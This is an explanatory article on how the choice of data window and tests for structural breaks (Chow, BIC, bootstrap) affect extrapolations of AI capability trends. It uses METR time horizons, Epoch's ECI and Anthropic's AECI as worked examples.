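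The bell curve guaranteed a limit, because the fitted rate eventually falls towards zero and the total stays finite. Huebner did compare this model with unlimited exponential growth, but innovation can fail to grow exponentially without heading for zero. He also divided the number of important events per year by the world's population, which grew by a factor of 3.77 during the twentieth century, so a constant number of events would appear as a 73% decline. Huebner acknowledges that the number of events rose, but more slowly than the population. His measure suits a question about how inventive the average person is, but someone forecasting the pace of technology would usually want the total number of events.

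In *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), Kurzweil calls Huebner's list arbitrary and says it has no basis as a measure of innovation. Kurzweil's own milestone lists are open to the same objection. Huebner's count has some support from a 2012 comparison by Woodley, in which it correlated at 0.865 with figures that Charles Murray had gathered for another purpose. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* mentions this comparison. But two series that both rise and fall slowly over centuries will often correlate strongly, so this is weaker evidence than a match between their yearly changes would be.

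John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, raised two more specific objections. The first concerns the end point of Huebner's other evidence, the number of US patents per head, which peaked around 1915. The last point on Huebner's chart was an average for 1990–1999, which concealed much of a recovery that was still under way. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reports that the patent rate had halved by 1985 and recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999, and that Smart put it at 95% with newer data. The two percentages may not cover quite the same patents, because a reader in the forum thread *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005) quotes Smart as saying that he used different tables from the patent office. Patent law also changed a great deal over the period, as the Adam Smith Institute points out, which weakens the patent evidence for either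 side.

Smart's second objection was that much progress now takes place out of sight. A Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars, but the technology under the bonnet is very different, and designing and manufacturing a modern car also takes a great deal of computing. Huebner replied, according to Adler, that a development which the chroniclers of technology don't notice is probably minor. This answer works only if the chroniclers apply the same standard to every century. There is reason to doubt that they do, because the list in Huebner's own paper has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner argues that removing such minor entries would make the decline steeper, whereas Smart's correction would make it shallower, so the size and even the direction of the error are uncertain. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler suggested to Adler that tracking capabilities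 directly, such as transport speed or the cost of computing, would be better. He said that some of these had grown exponentially and others had not.

Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) made a much larger count in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, using language models to extract 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia. They stop at 1999 because Wikipedia may not yet cover later innovations fully. Huebner used events up to 2003 from a book published in 2004, so missing recent entries may have exaggerated the last part of the decline he found, but they can hardly explain a decline that lasted a century.

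Buera and colleagues find that innovations per head rose enormously over the very long run, though they could still have declined near the end. Their results for individual countries test Huebner's account more directly. Britain stagnated after the first Industrial Revolution, and Germany and France declined after the Second World War, but the United States rose steadily for two centuries, contrary to what Huebner inferred from its patents. These country figures also lag, because each covers the preceding 50 years. The years in that window are on average 24.5 years old, so the value for 1999 is centred on the mid-1970s, and a slowdown that began in the late 1980s would barely show.

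## Choosing how many years of data to fit

After deciding which data points to include, a forecaster has to choose how many years of data to fit. A longer window makes the forecast less sensitive to noise but more likely to reflect an outdated trend. Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off. If history were repeated many times with different noise, bias would be the error in the average forecast, and variance would measure how much the forecasts varied between repetitions.

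### What extra years are worth

Suppose a series has one value a year, and each value misses a straight line by a random amount with variance σ² that has nothing to do with the misses in other years. The slope that least squares finds from n values then has the variance

Var(b) = 12σ² / (n(n² − 1))

The denominator grows almost as fast as n³, so doubling the window cuts the slope's variance to about an eighth and its standard error (the square root of the variance) by a factor of about 2.8. The effect is this large because a longer window both adds points and spreads them further apart. Doubling the number of points within the same years only halves the variance.

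Old data are worth much less if the shocks persist. In a random walk with drift, each value equals the previous one plus a fixed amount μ plus a random shock, and nothing pulls the series back towards a line. The natural estimate of μ is the average yearly change. When a forecaster adds up n yearly changes, all the values in the middle cancel, which leaves

estimated μ = (last value − first value) / n

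If σ² is now the variance of the yearly shocks, this estimate has variance σ²/n. Doubling the window only halves the variance, and an unusual first or last value affects the estimate directly, however many good values lie between them. With σ = 0.1, going from 10 years of data to 20 lowers the standard error of the growth rate from 0.032 to 0.022. With independent noise of the same size, the standard error falls from 0.0095 to 0.0036.

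Most real series contain both independent noise and persistent shocks. A lucky test result affects only one model's score, while a better training method carries over to every later model. A forecaster who treats persistent shocks as independent noise will report too narrow an interval and put too much trust in a long series.

### A worked example with a bend

Suppose a noise-free series, measured on a log10 scale where one unit is a factor of ten, starts at 0, rises 0.3 a year for 20 years and then 0.1 a year for 10. It reaches 6 in year 20 and 7 in year 30. The table shows the forecasts for year 40 from five fitting windows, all ending in year 30.

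| First year fitted | Slope per year | Forecast from the fitted line | Forecast from the last point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.247 | 10.3 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.229 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 0.154 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

If the slow trend lasts, the series will reach 8.0, so the fit to the last 11 points will be exactly right and the fit to all 31 will be too high by a factor of about 200. If the old trend resumes in year 30, the series will reach 10.0, so the 11-point fit will be too low by a factor of 100 and the 31-point fit will be too high by a factor of only about 2.

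Part of the long fit's error exists before the forecast begins. In year 30 its line is at 7.85 while the series is at 7.0, so the line is seven times too high. The last column of the table removes this error by starting from the last observed value and using only the slope of the fit. That lowers the 31-point forecast to 9.5, which is about 29 times too high if the slow trend lasts. But any error in the last value then carries through the whole forecast. If a lucky result makes that value twice as high as it should be, the forecast doubles too.

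Noise changes the comparison less than one might expect here. If the points scatter around the trend by a factor of two (σ = 0.3), the forecast for year 40 has a standard error of 0.44 for the short fit (11 points) and 0.16 for the long fit (31 points). But if the slow trend lasts, the long fit is also off by 2.3 units on average. The scatter would then have to reach a factor of about 50 before the long fit had the smaller expected squared error.

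If growth had slowed less, from 0.3 to 0.27 a year, the long fit's bias would be only 0.35, and it would beat the short fit with the same factor-of-two scatter. The forecaster should then use all 31 points, despite knowing that the trend has changed.

### METR's doubling times by start year

The trend in METR's time horizon depends heavily on the start year. Time Horizon 1.1, from January 2026, gives doubling times for three start years, alongside the figures from METR's older set of tasks. The last column below extends each new trend to April 2026, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

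| First year fitted | Doubling time in days, old tasks | Doubling time in days, new tasks | Projected horizon, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 | 8.6 hours |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) | 10.8 hours |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 15.2 hours |

METR gives no uncertainty interval for the fits from 2024, or for the new fit from 2019, which joins old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new ones for later models. The new series has only 11 record-setting models, and the fit from 2024 uses fewer. Starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 changes the doubling time by a factor of 2.2, but in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, uncertainty about the human task times never changed it by as much as 10%.

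METR's revised task set made recent growth look faster. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, then re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the late ones makes the fitted line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. Human testers had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

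METR had faced the same choice a year earlier. Kwa and colleagues found that models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, but they considered any extrapolation from so few models fragile. They therefore wrote 66 tasks that take people only seconds, so that they could measure models back to GPT-2. The longer series gave a doubling time of 212 days (171 to 249), and they predicted that models would reach a horizon of one working month in late 2029. Extrapolating the trend from 2024 to early 2025 instead gave a 50% probability that this would happen in 2027 or early 2028.

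They also compared the effects of errors in the growth rate and in the level. In a forecast that starts from OpenAI's o1 model, which has a horizon of 39 minutes, a doubling time twice as long would delay the one-month horizon by 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would delay it by only 0.6 years. The choice of window mainly affects the growth rate, so for a distant forecast it can matter more than a fairly large error in measuring the horizon.

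Another reason for caution about the fits that start in 2023 and 2024 is that some of their steepness may come from the scale. Models crossed most of the range between 2 and 30 minutes in those two years, from GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes to o1 at 39, and Nguyen and Fithian found that range unusually easy to cross. But growth stayed fast afterwards. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days. That figure uses only two models, both with wide intervals, but it is much closer to the recent trends than to 196.5 days.

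### Why one new model could not settle the question

Each projection in the table is 320 × 2^(134/T) minutes, where T is the doubling time in days and 134 is the approximate number of days between Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. METR's interval for Mythos, 8.5 to 55 hours, contains all three projections. The central estimate of at least 16 hours is above all three, which suggests the faster trends fit better, but METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks.

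The projection from the 2019 trend is only just above the interval's lower end of 8.5 hours. It uses an estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 that predates METR's regularisation correction of March 2026. If the correction lowered that estimate by even 1%, the projection would fall below the interval.

The starting value is more uncertain than the difference between the trends. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Starting from the top of it, the slowest trend reaches 19.5 hours by April 2026, and starting from the bottom, the fastest reaches only 8.1. (The errors for the two Claude models are probably related, because both attempted the same tasks, so these extremes overstate the problem somewhat.)

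Waiting makes it easier to tell the projections apart, because the ratio between the fastest and slowest doubles about every 161 days. The ratio was 1.8 in April 2026 and reached 4.8 a year after Opus 4.5. Until about February 2027, an interval as wide as the one for Mythos, whose top is 6.5 times its bottom, could still contain both projections.

A single model can also bend a short trend. In a fit to n evenly spaced points, an error of e in the newest value changes the slope by

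6e / (n(n + 1))

When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7.2. Suppose six models appear two months apart and the true doubling time is three months. Measuring the newest model's horizon 40% too low would raise the fitted doubling time to 3.6 months. With twelve models, the same error would raise it to only 3.1 months.

### When data from before a break still help

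Discarding all the data from before a trend changed can make forecasts worse, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. Many forecasters do this when they believe a trend has changed. Older data bias the forecast, but they usually make it less noisy, and for a while after the change the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias.

Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, derive a formula for the simplest case, a random walk whose drift changes once. The forecaster averages m yearly changes from after the break and k from before it, so n = m + k. If λ is the size of the break divided by σ, the expected squared error of next year's forecast is

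σ² × [1 + (λk/n)² + 1/n]

The 1 comes from next year's shock, which nobody can predict. The middle term is the squared bias, and the last is the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppose the break happened five years ago and is half as large as a typical yearly shock (λ = 0.5). With no older data, the last two terms add up to 0.200. Adding three older years lowers the sum to 0.160, but it is back at 0.200 with twenty and reaches 0.223 with 45, so in this case using more than twenty older years is worse than using none.

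The formula implies that adding one older year reduces the error if λ² is less than (m + 1)/m, so the break must be at most slightly larger than a typical shock. Keeping a very long history beats discarding it only if λ is below about 1/√m. Pesaran and Timmermann reach similar conclusions for regressions in general. Older data are most useful when the break is small, few observations follow it, and the series has become noisier since the break. If the noise changed but the trend didn't, the forecaster should use all the data.

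If METR's trend did break around 2024, the break was large. The fit from 2019 implies 1.9 doublings a year, and the fit from 2024 implies 4.1. The pace before 2024 must have been slower than 1.9, because the fit from 2019 includes the fast years. Under the random-walk formula, older data would help only if growth normally varied by about two doublings from one year to the next, and METR's chart is far too smooth for that.

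But a forecaster has to estimate the size of the break from the same few recent points. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) notes that the date of a recent break may be easy to identify while its size remains unclear, and concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose a window. Once there are enough data to measure the break well, there are also enough to forecast without the older years.

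Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series of 100 to 200 observations with breaks of known size and compared several methods over 5,000 runs. The method that estimated the best mixture of old and new data usually did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break. Estimating the date of the break first helped when the break was large, but when it was small, averaging forecasts over many windows without estimating the date worked better. When there was no break, using all the data was best, but the other methods did at most 2% or 3% worse.

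### Letting the data choose the window

A forecaster can also try many start dates, use each to predict the most recent part of the series and keep the one that predicts best. In their simulations, Pesaran and Timmermann reserved the last quarter of the data for this comparison. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) tests a related method on simulated data. The chosen window did almost as well as the full sample when the process generating the data stayed the same, and its typical error was at least 28% lower than the full sample's when the process changed. METR's series is much shorter, with only 11 record-setting models. The last quarter would contain about three, so one unusual model could decide the start date.

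*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that starts with a short window of data and tests whether to use a longer one. In one example, a series has 500 values and its mean changes halfway through. The average of all 500 lies midway between the old mean and the new one, so it differs from the average of the last 250 by half the change. The method rejects the 500-value window if the square of that difference exceeds a threshold, and otherwise keeps it.

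Changing METR's set of tasks was enough to reverse the result of an informal version of this check. With the old tasks, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which includes the 195.8 days since 2019, so a forecaster had little reason to drop the early models. With the new tasks, the interval is 107 to 161 days and the doubling time since 2019 is well outside it, which seems to favor dropping them. The check is informal because the two fits share most of their models and METR's intervals mainly reflect which tasks it used.

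### Weighting old data and averaging over windows

A forecaster can give old data less weight instead of dropping them. Exponential weighting multiplies a point's weight by a constant slightly below 1 for every period of its age. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* suggests averaging forecasts that use constants from 0.96 to 0.99, which halve the weight after 17 and 69 periods. Those values suit long economic series, but in a series of eleven models, a constant of 0.96 would leave the oldest with two-thirds of the newest one's weight, so the result would be close to an unweighted fit.

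Old points also have more influence over a slope than their weights alone would give them, because they lie far from the middle of the data. If the weights in the 31-point example halve every five years, the point from year 0 counts for only 1/64 as much as the one from year 30. The fitted slope is still 0.195, almost twice the current rate, and the line reaches 9.3 in year 40.

The weights should depend on how the trend changes. According to the same 2024 paper, Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich found that weights close to exponential are best when a trend drifts in frequent small steps. When breaks are rare and large, changing the weights at the breaks makes more sense. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, keep every observation but weight each stretch between breaks differently, and report smaller squared errors in simulations.

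Averaging forecasts over several windows has a similar effect, because every window includes the newest points and only the longest includes the oldest. In the 31-point example, the five forecasts that start from the last point average 8.9, which is about seven times too high if the slow trend lasts and 14 times too low if the old one resumes. Both errors are large, but the forecaster avoids being wrong by a factor of 100.

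Pesaran and Pick calculated how averaging over windows changes the expected squared forecast error with 100 observations. With no break, averaging raises the error from 1.010σ² to 1.018σ². With a break of one σ ten observations before the end, it lowers the error from 1.82σ² to 1.51σ². Using only the last ten observations would lower it to 1.10σ², but that requires knowing the date of the break. On weekly returns for 20 stock-index futures, averaging had the smallest error of the methods they tried, but many of the differences were too small to rule out chance. These results are for forecasts one step ahead. Over longer horizons the error in the growth rate accumulates, so the choice of windows to average matters more.

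For the time horizon, the forecaster should average growth rates rather than doubling times, because growth rates add up along the logarithmic trend. Averaging the growth rates from METR's three start years gives one doubling every 125 days. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at that rate gives a one-month horizon in August 2027, while the fastest and slowest fits give February 2027 and summer 2028. The average is useful to someone who needs a single date, but it should appear next to the range because the three fits differ by almost a year and a half.

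### The case for using all relevant data

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, advise forecasters to use the longest series of valid and relevant data, mainly because the start date could otherwise be cherry-picked. They cite a study by McNown, Rogers and Little in which the same method predicted rising fertility from 5 years of data and falling fertility from 30. They also cite a 1950 review which found that population forecasters had overemphasized recent trends.

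Long series are also more likely to include rare events. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many forecasters fitted their models to short windows that contained only calm years and left out earlier turbulence.

Armstrong and colleagues list no comparative tests of this guideline, although they collected tests for most of their 28. They derive it from the general principle that forecasters should be conservative. They have better evidence for damping, which means forecasting less change than the fitted trend implies. Damping reduced errors by 12% on average in eight papers on unstable series. They also recommend it when a forecast covers a longer period than the data, as a five-year extrapolation of METR's trend since 2024 would.

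Fildes and Petropoulos (2014), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, accept the main ideas but object to applying the rule automatically, because no extrapolation method suits every problem. The words "valid and relevant" also leave the hardest decision open. Armstrong and his coauthors use the example of Moore's law, which they state as computer performance doubling roughly every two years. They say it would not be conservative to assume a slowdown without strong evidence that the causes of the trend had changed. But growth in microprocessor performance on the SPEC tests had already slowed after 2004, to a doubling every 2.7 years, and the causes had changed too, because clock speeds had stalled.

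A known cause of faster growth is therefore a better reason to fit fewer years of data than a steep last year. Kwa and colleagues suggested that growth has been faster since 2024 because developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. They thought this was more likely than not to raise the growth rate, but it could also be a one-time gain that runs out. In that case, the years before 2024 would again be the better guide to the growth rate, but the forecast should still start from the level the newest models have reached.

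## Testing whether the trend has changed

A forecaster who drops the early years assumes that the trend broke at about the date when the remaining data begin. Statistical tests can check this assumption by comparing the fit of one line with the fit of two. These tests are reliable when the date comes from outside the data, such as from a known change in how developers train models, but much less so when the forecaster chose the date by looking at the chart.

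### The Chow test

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. The forecaster proposes a break date, fits one line to all n points and adds up the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Call this sum S₁. The next step is to fit one line to the points before the date and another to the points after it, and to add up the squared distances from both. Call this sum S₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with the scatter that remains:

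F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

The 2 is there because the second line adds two parameters, its own intercept and slope. The two lines together have four, which gives n − 4. If the trend never changed, and the points miss it by independent, normally distributed amounts of the same typical size, F is usually near 1. The probability that it reaches some value f or more by chance is then

p = (1 + 2f / (n − 4))^(−(n − 4)/2)

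Suppose a model series scores 12, 18, 28, 42, 58, 82, 102 and 118 in eight successive years, and the forecaster had reason to expect a break after the fourth. One line through all eight points has a slope of 16 a year, and S₁ = 294. Separate lines through the first four and last four points have slopes of 10 and 20, and S₂ = 32. So F = (262 / 2) / (32 / 4) ≈ 16.4. If the trend had not changed, an F at least this large would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time.

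The ordinary Chow test assumes that misses are independent. When shocks persist, as in a random walk with drift, two lines often fit far better than one even though the drift never changed, so the test reports too many breaks.

A low F doesn't prove that the trend is steady either. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* sets out to check whether a bent line fits METR's time horizons better than a straight one, treating the change as a random fluke if it doesn't. But in a short series, a real change can easily go undetected. With four evenly spaced models on each side of a known break, the estimated difference in slope has a standard error of 0.63σ per release, where σ is the typical size of the misses. With eight models on each side, it falls to 0.22σ.

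### Why searching for the date produces false breaks

Forecasters usually notice a bend first and then test for a break at that date. The p-value from the formula is then too low, because they picked the date where two lines fit well. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level on data with no break would have a 46% chance of giving at least one false alarm. The real chance for twelve dates is lower, because tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data. But in a long series, testing every date except those in the first and last 15% of the data still gives a false alarm about 40% of the time.

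Climate scientists argued for years over a date of this kind. A strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, made 1998 exceptionally hot, and temperatures seemed to level off afterwards. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported in 2013 that the world had warmed by 0.05°C per decade from 1998 to 2012, compared with 0.12°C per decade since 1951. In the same report, the fifteen-year trends starting in 1995 and 1996 were 0.13°C and 0.14°C per decade, more than double the trend starting in 1998.

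Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, found no significant slowdown in warming. The data were consistent with steady warming since the 1970s plus ordinary short-term variation, and some researchers who claimed a pause had not accounted for choosing its start date after seeing the data. By the same standard, the record heat of 2014, 2015 and 2016 was not evidence that warming had sped up. A simpler warning sign was that a line fitted from 1998 onwards began well above the end of the line for the earlier years, so a pause required a sudden jump in temperature just before it.

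### Thresholds, penalties and resampling

One remedy is to require a higher F when the break date was found by searching. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how large the biggest F is likely to be when someone searches over dates in a series without a break. In a long series, F has to exceed about 3.0 to be significant at the 5% level if the date was known in advance, and about 5.9 if it was found by searching the middle 70% of the data. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks in 1998. In one version, the forecaster finds the best single break, tests the data on each side of it for another, and continues until no new break is significant.

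Another remedy is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges a model for every parameter it uses:

BIC = n ln(S / n) + k ln n

Here S is the sum of squared distances and k is the number of parameters. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. A break adds three parameters (an intercept, a slope and the date), so two lines are preferred to one only if n ln(S₁ / S₂) is greater than 3 ln n.

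The bootstrap uses simulation instead of tables and formulas. The forecaster fits a single line to the data, then makes thousands of artificial series with no break by shuffling the residuals and adding them back to the line. The forecaster then runs the full search for a break on each series. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as big as the largest F in the real data. This method suits AI data because Andrews's thresholds are for long series, and most AI series have fewer than twenty points.

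*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applies the bootstrap to a new measure of how well AI models design experiments. In each of eight machine-learning tasks, a model proposes experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. The coding agent is the same for everyone, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At least two human experts did each task under the same conditions, and their best attempt became the baseline.

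The compute multiplier is the computing time experts need to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needs. If experts need 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, so experts matched its final score with about 7% of its budget, or under three hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

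Jaffe and Sherburn tried a break at every release date that left at least three frontier models on each side. The best date was 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Two lines raised R², the share of the variation that the fit explains, from 0.82 to 0.96. With 17 frontier models, these rounded figures imply

F ≈ [(0.96 − 0.82) / 2] / [(1 − 0.96) / 13] ≈ 23

The unrounded F was 26.5. The same search on 3,000 artificial series without a break produced an F that large in fewer than one in a thousand. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it.

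The date of the break is less certain than its existence. The search for the break was repeated on 1,000 resamples of the tasks and runs. The break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of the samples and at GPT-5.4, released three months later, in 20%. In most of the others, it fell at Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.7. When the date is allowed to vary, the interval for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months. Fixing the date narrows the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months, but leaves out the uncertainty about when the break happened. Even the wider interval is entirely below the one for the earlier years (6.6 to 54 months).

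The same attempts give a different answer on another measure. The performance multiplier compares a model's final score with the expert's and ignores how quickly the model got there. It doubled every 14.6 months throughout, and the largest F was 7.2. Had they fixed the date in advance, the formula above would give p ≈ 0.8% and they would have reported a break. After accounting for the search, the bootstrap gave 12%. (The search over twelve dates can raise the p-value to at most about 9%. The rest probably comes from misses that don't follow a normal distribution.)

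BIC would have accepted this break. An F of 7.2 with 17 points means that S₁ is 2.1 times S₂, so n ln(S₁ / S₂) is 12.7, well above the penalty of 3 ln 17 ≈ 8.5. In a series this short, BIC accepts any break with an F above about 4.2. BIC is reasonable for choosing among several curves, but it protects only weakly against false breaks.

The measure may account for part of the difference between the two results. If experts improve quickly in the first few hours and slowly later on, a small gain in a model's final score saves many more hours near the expert's level than it does further down. Steady improvement in scores would then appear as accelerating growth in the compute multiplier. Which result is used matters for forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, an existing model of how quickly AI might automate AI research, the median date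 for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation.

### A jump in level or a change in slope

The Chow test can't distinguish between two kinds of break, because it looks for both at once. They are easier to separate in a single equation:

y = a + bt + cD + dD(t − t*)

D is 0 before the break date t* and 1 after it. The constant c is a one-time jump in level and d is a lasting change in slope. A jump raises every later forecast by the same amount, while a change in slope adds more each year. If c = 6 and d = 0, fitting one line to two years of data with the jump in the middle will overestimate the growth rate by 4.5 points a year.

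Ho and colleagues place the best-documented recent break in AI progress in April 2024, when the growth of the capability score behind ECI rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Their single line over the whole period rises 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Both slopes fall outside that interval, which assumes one unbroken trend. Their formula for converting capability scores into time horizons gives doubling times of about 6.4 months before the break and 3.3 months after it, close to METR's figures for its trends since 2019 and 2024. This support is only partly independent, because they fitted the formula using METR's own data.

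Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth accelerated by 90% in ECI in April 2024 and by 40% in METR's time horizon in October 2024. Both dates roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But OpenAI released the first ones, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in ECI. The flat stretch before the break may partly explain its early date. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on ECI in March 2023, and almost a year later the highest score was 126.5.

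The scores also show the jump. In Epoch AI's data, o1-mini scored 136.6, and the best model before it, released twelve weeks earlier, scored 130. That gain would take almost six months even at the faster pace that followed. The slope also changed, with the frontier rising by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If there had been only a jump, growth would have gone back to 6 points a year.

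Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures and reaches much the same conclusion. On ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best fit is a separate line for reasoning models that starts higher and rises two to three times as fast as the line for other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, shows no acceleration. It allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained models for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a change in the trend. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

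Frequent releases can also skew this test, because a fit that weights every model equally gives more weight to months with many launches. Epoch AI therefore also ran its analysis with a value filled in for every day between record-setting models, and got broadly the same results.

### How the break date changed the figures for Claude Mythos Preview

A break near the end of a series is the hardest to measure. Anthropic faced this problem in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which introduced AECI, the company's version of ECI. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for an acceleration, Anthropic fitted one line to the frontier series of its own models up to a chosen model and another from that model on, then divided the second slope by the first. Three different break dates gave ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

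*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* lists the slopes for two of the dates. The last two columns below follow from those slopes and the release dates.

| Break placed at | AECI points a year before | AECI points a year after | Ratio | Months to Mythos Preview | Rise of the later line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 4.4 | 10.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 2.0 | 11.3 points |

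The two later lines rise by almost the same amount, but the second is more than twice as steep, mainly because it covers less than half the time. Both slopes depend on one unusually good model and would have been much lower if Anthropic had announced it two months later.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolates from the steep slopes. It converts the 4.28-fold speed-up into a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview. Assuming that the horizon then doubles every month, which corresponds to a speed-up of about three times, it projects a horizon of more than five years of full-time human work by the end of 2026. The article describes this outcome as unlikely and Mythos Preview as probably an outlier. The upper end of METR's later interval for the model is 55 hours, well below 87.

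The alternative is a jump with no change in slope. Anthropic later fitted a single line to its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above it. The slope ratio left out this evidence that the old trend had continued, because Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview and so was not part of the frontier. But Opus 4.7 is weak evidence if Mythos Preview belongs to a new, larger class of models, as leaked information suggested.

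Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio changed much. It also recalculated the index at each past release, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. It said its greatest source of uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since few were hard enough for Mythos Preview, and that it did not know whether the steeper trend would last.

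### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Later models made the choice of break date less important. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. It estimated that growth in AECI had sped up 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. That estimate is close to the ratio for Mythos Preview with the break at Opus 4.5, and far from 4.28. If growth really went from 15 to 28.5 points a year in October 2025, putting the break two months too early would lower the ratio only from 1.9 to about 1.8, given a full year of data after the break.

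Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. This is wider than the statistical interval because METR also doubted the measure and the baseline. The measure, AECI, relies on tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

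Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and according to Infobae it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public with a ratio and an interval and few of the data points behind them.

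The missing points bear on whether Anthropic's growth jumped once or became steeper. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone could fit a single step at Mythos Preview with no change in the growth rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) He argues that the unreleased models METR saw rule this out. Including those models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. But unreleased models have newer scores than public ones, so a series that adds them only at the end is further ahead of public releases there than in its earlier part. A fair comparison would date every model the same way, for instance by when its training finished.

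The blogger nostalgebraist objects that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, at different dates. If so, a frontier that combines the two companies has two breaks and looks like continuing acceleration. Epoch AI's ECI scores allow a rough check. The table gives points per year, calculated from the first and last model in each period.

| Company | Before the first reasoning models | Autumn 2024 to autumn 2025 | From autumn 2025 |
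|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.0 (GPT-4 to GPT-4o) | 12.8 (o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro) | 21.1 (GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 11.5 (Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 13.5 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5) | 22.4 (Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5) |

The 2024 break clearly comes from OpenAI's models. The growth rate of their scores rose sixfold, in addition to a 7.6-point jump between GPT-4o and o1-mini, while the growth rate for Anthropic's models hardly changed. Anthropic's acceleration came a year later, and the ratio of 1.7 in these public scores is close to METR's 1.9.

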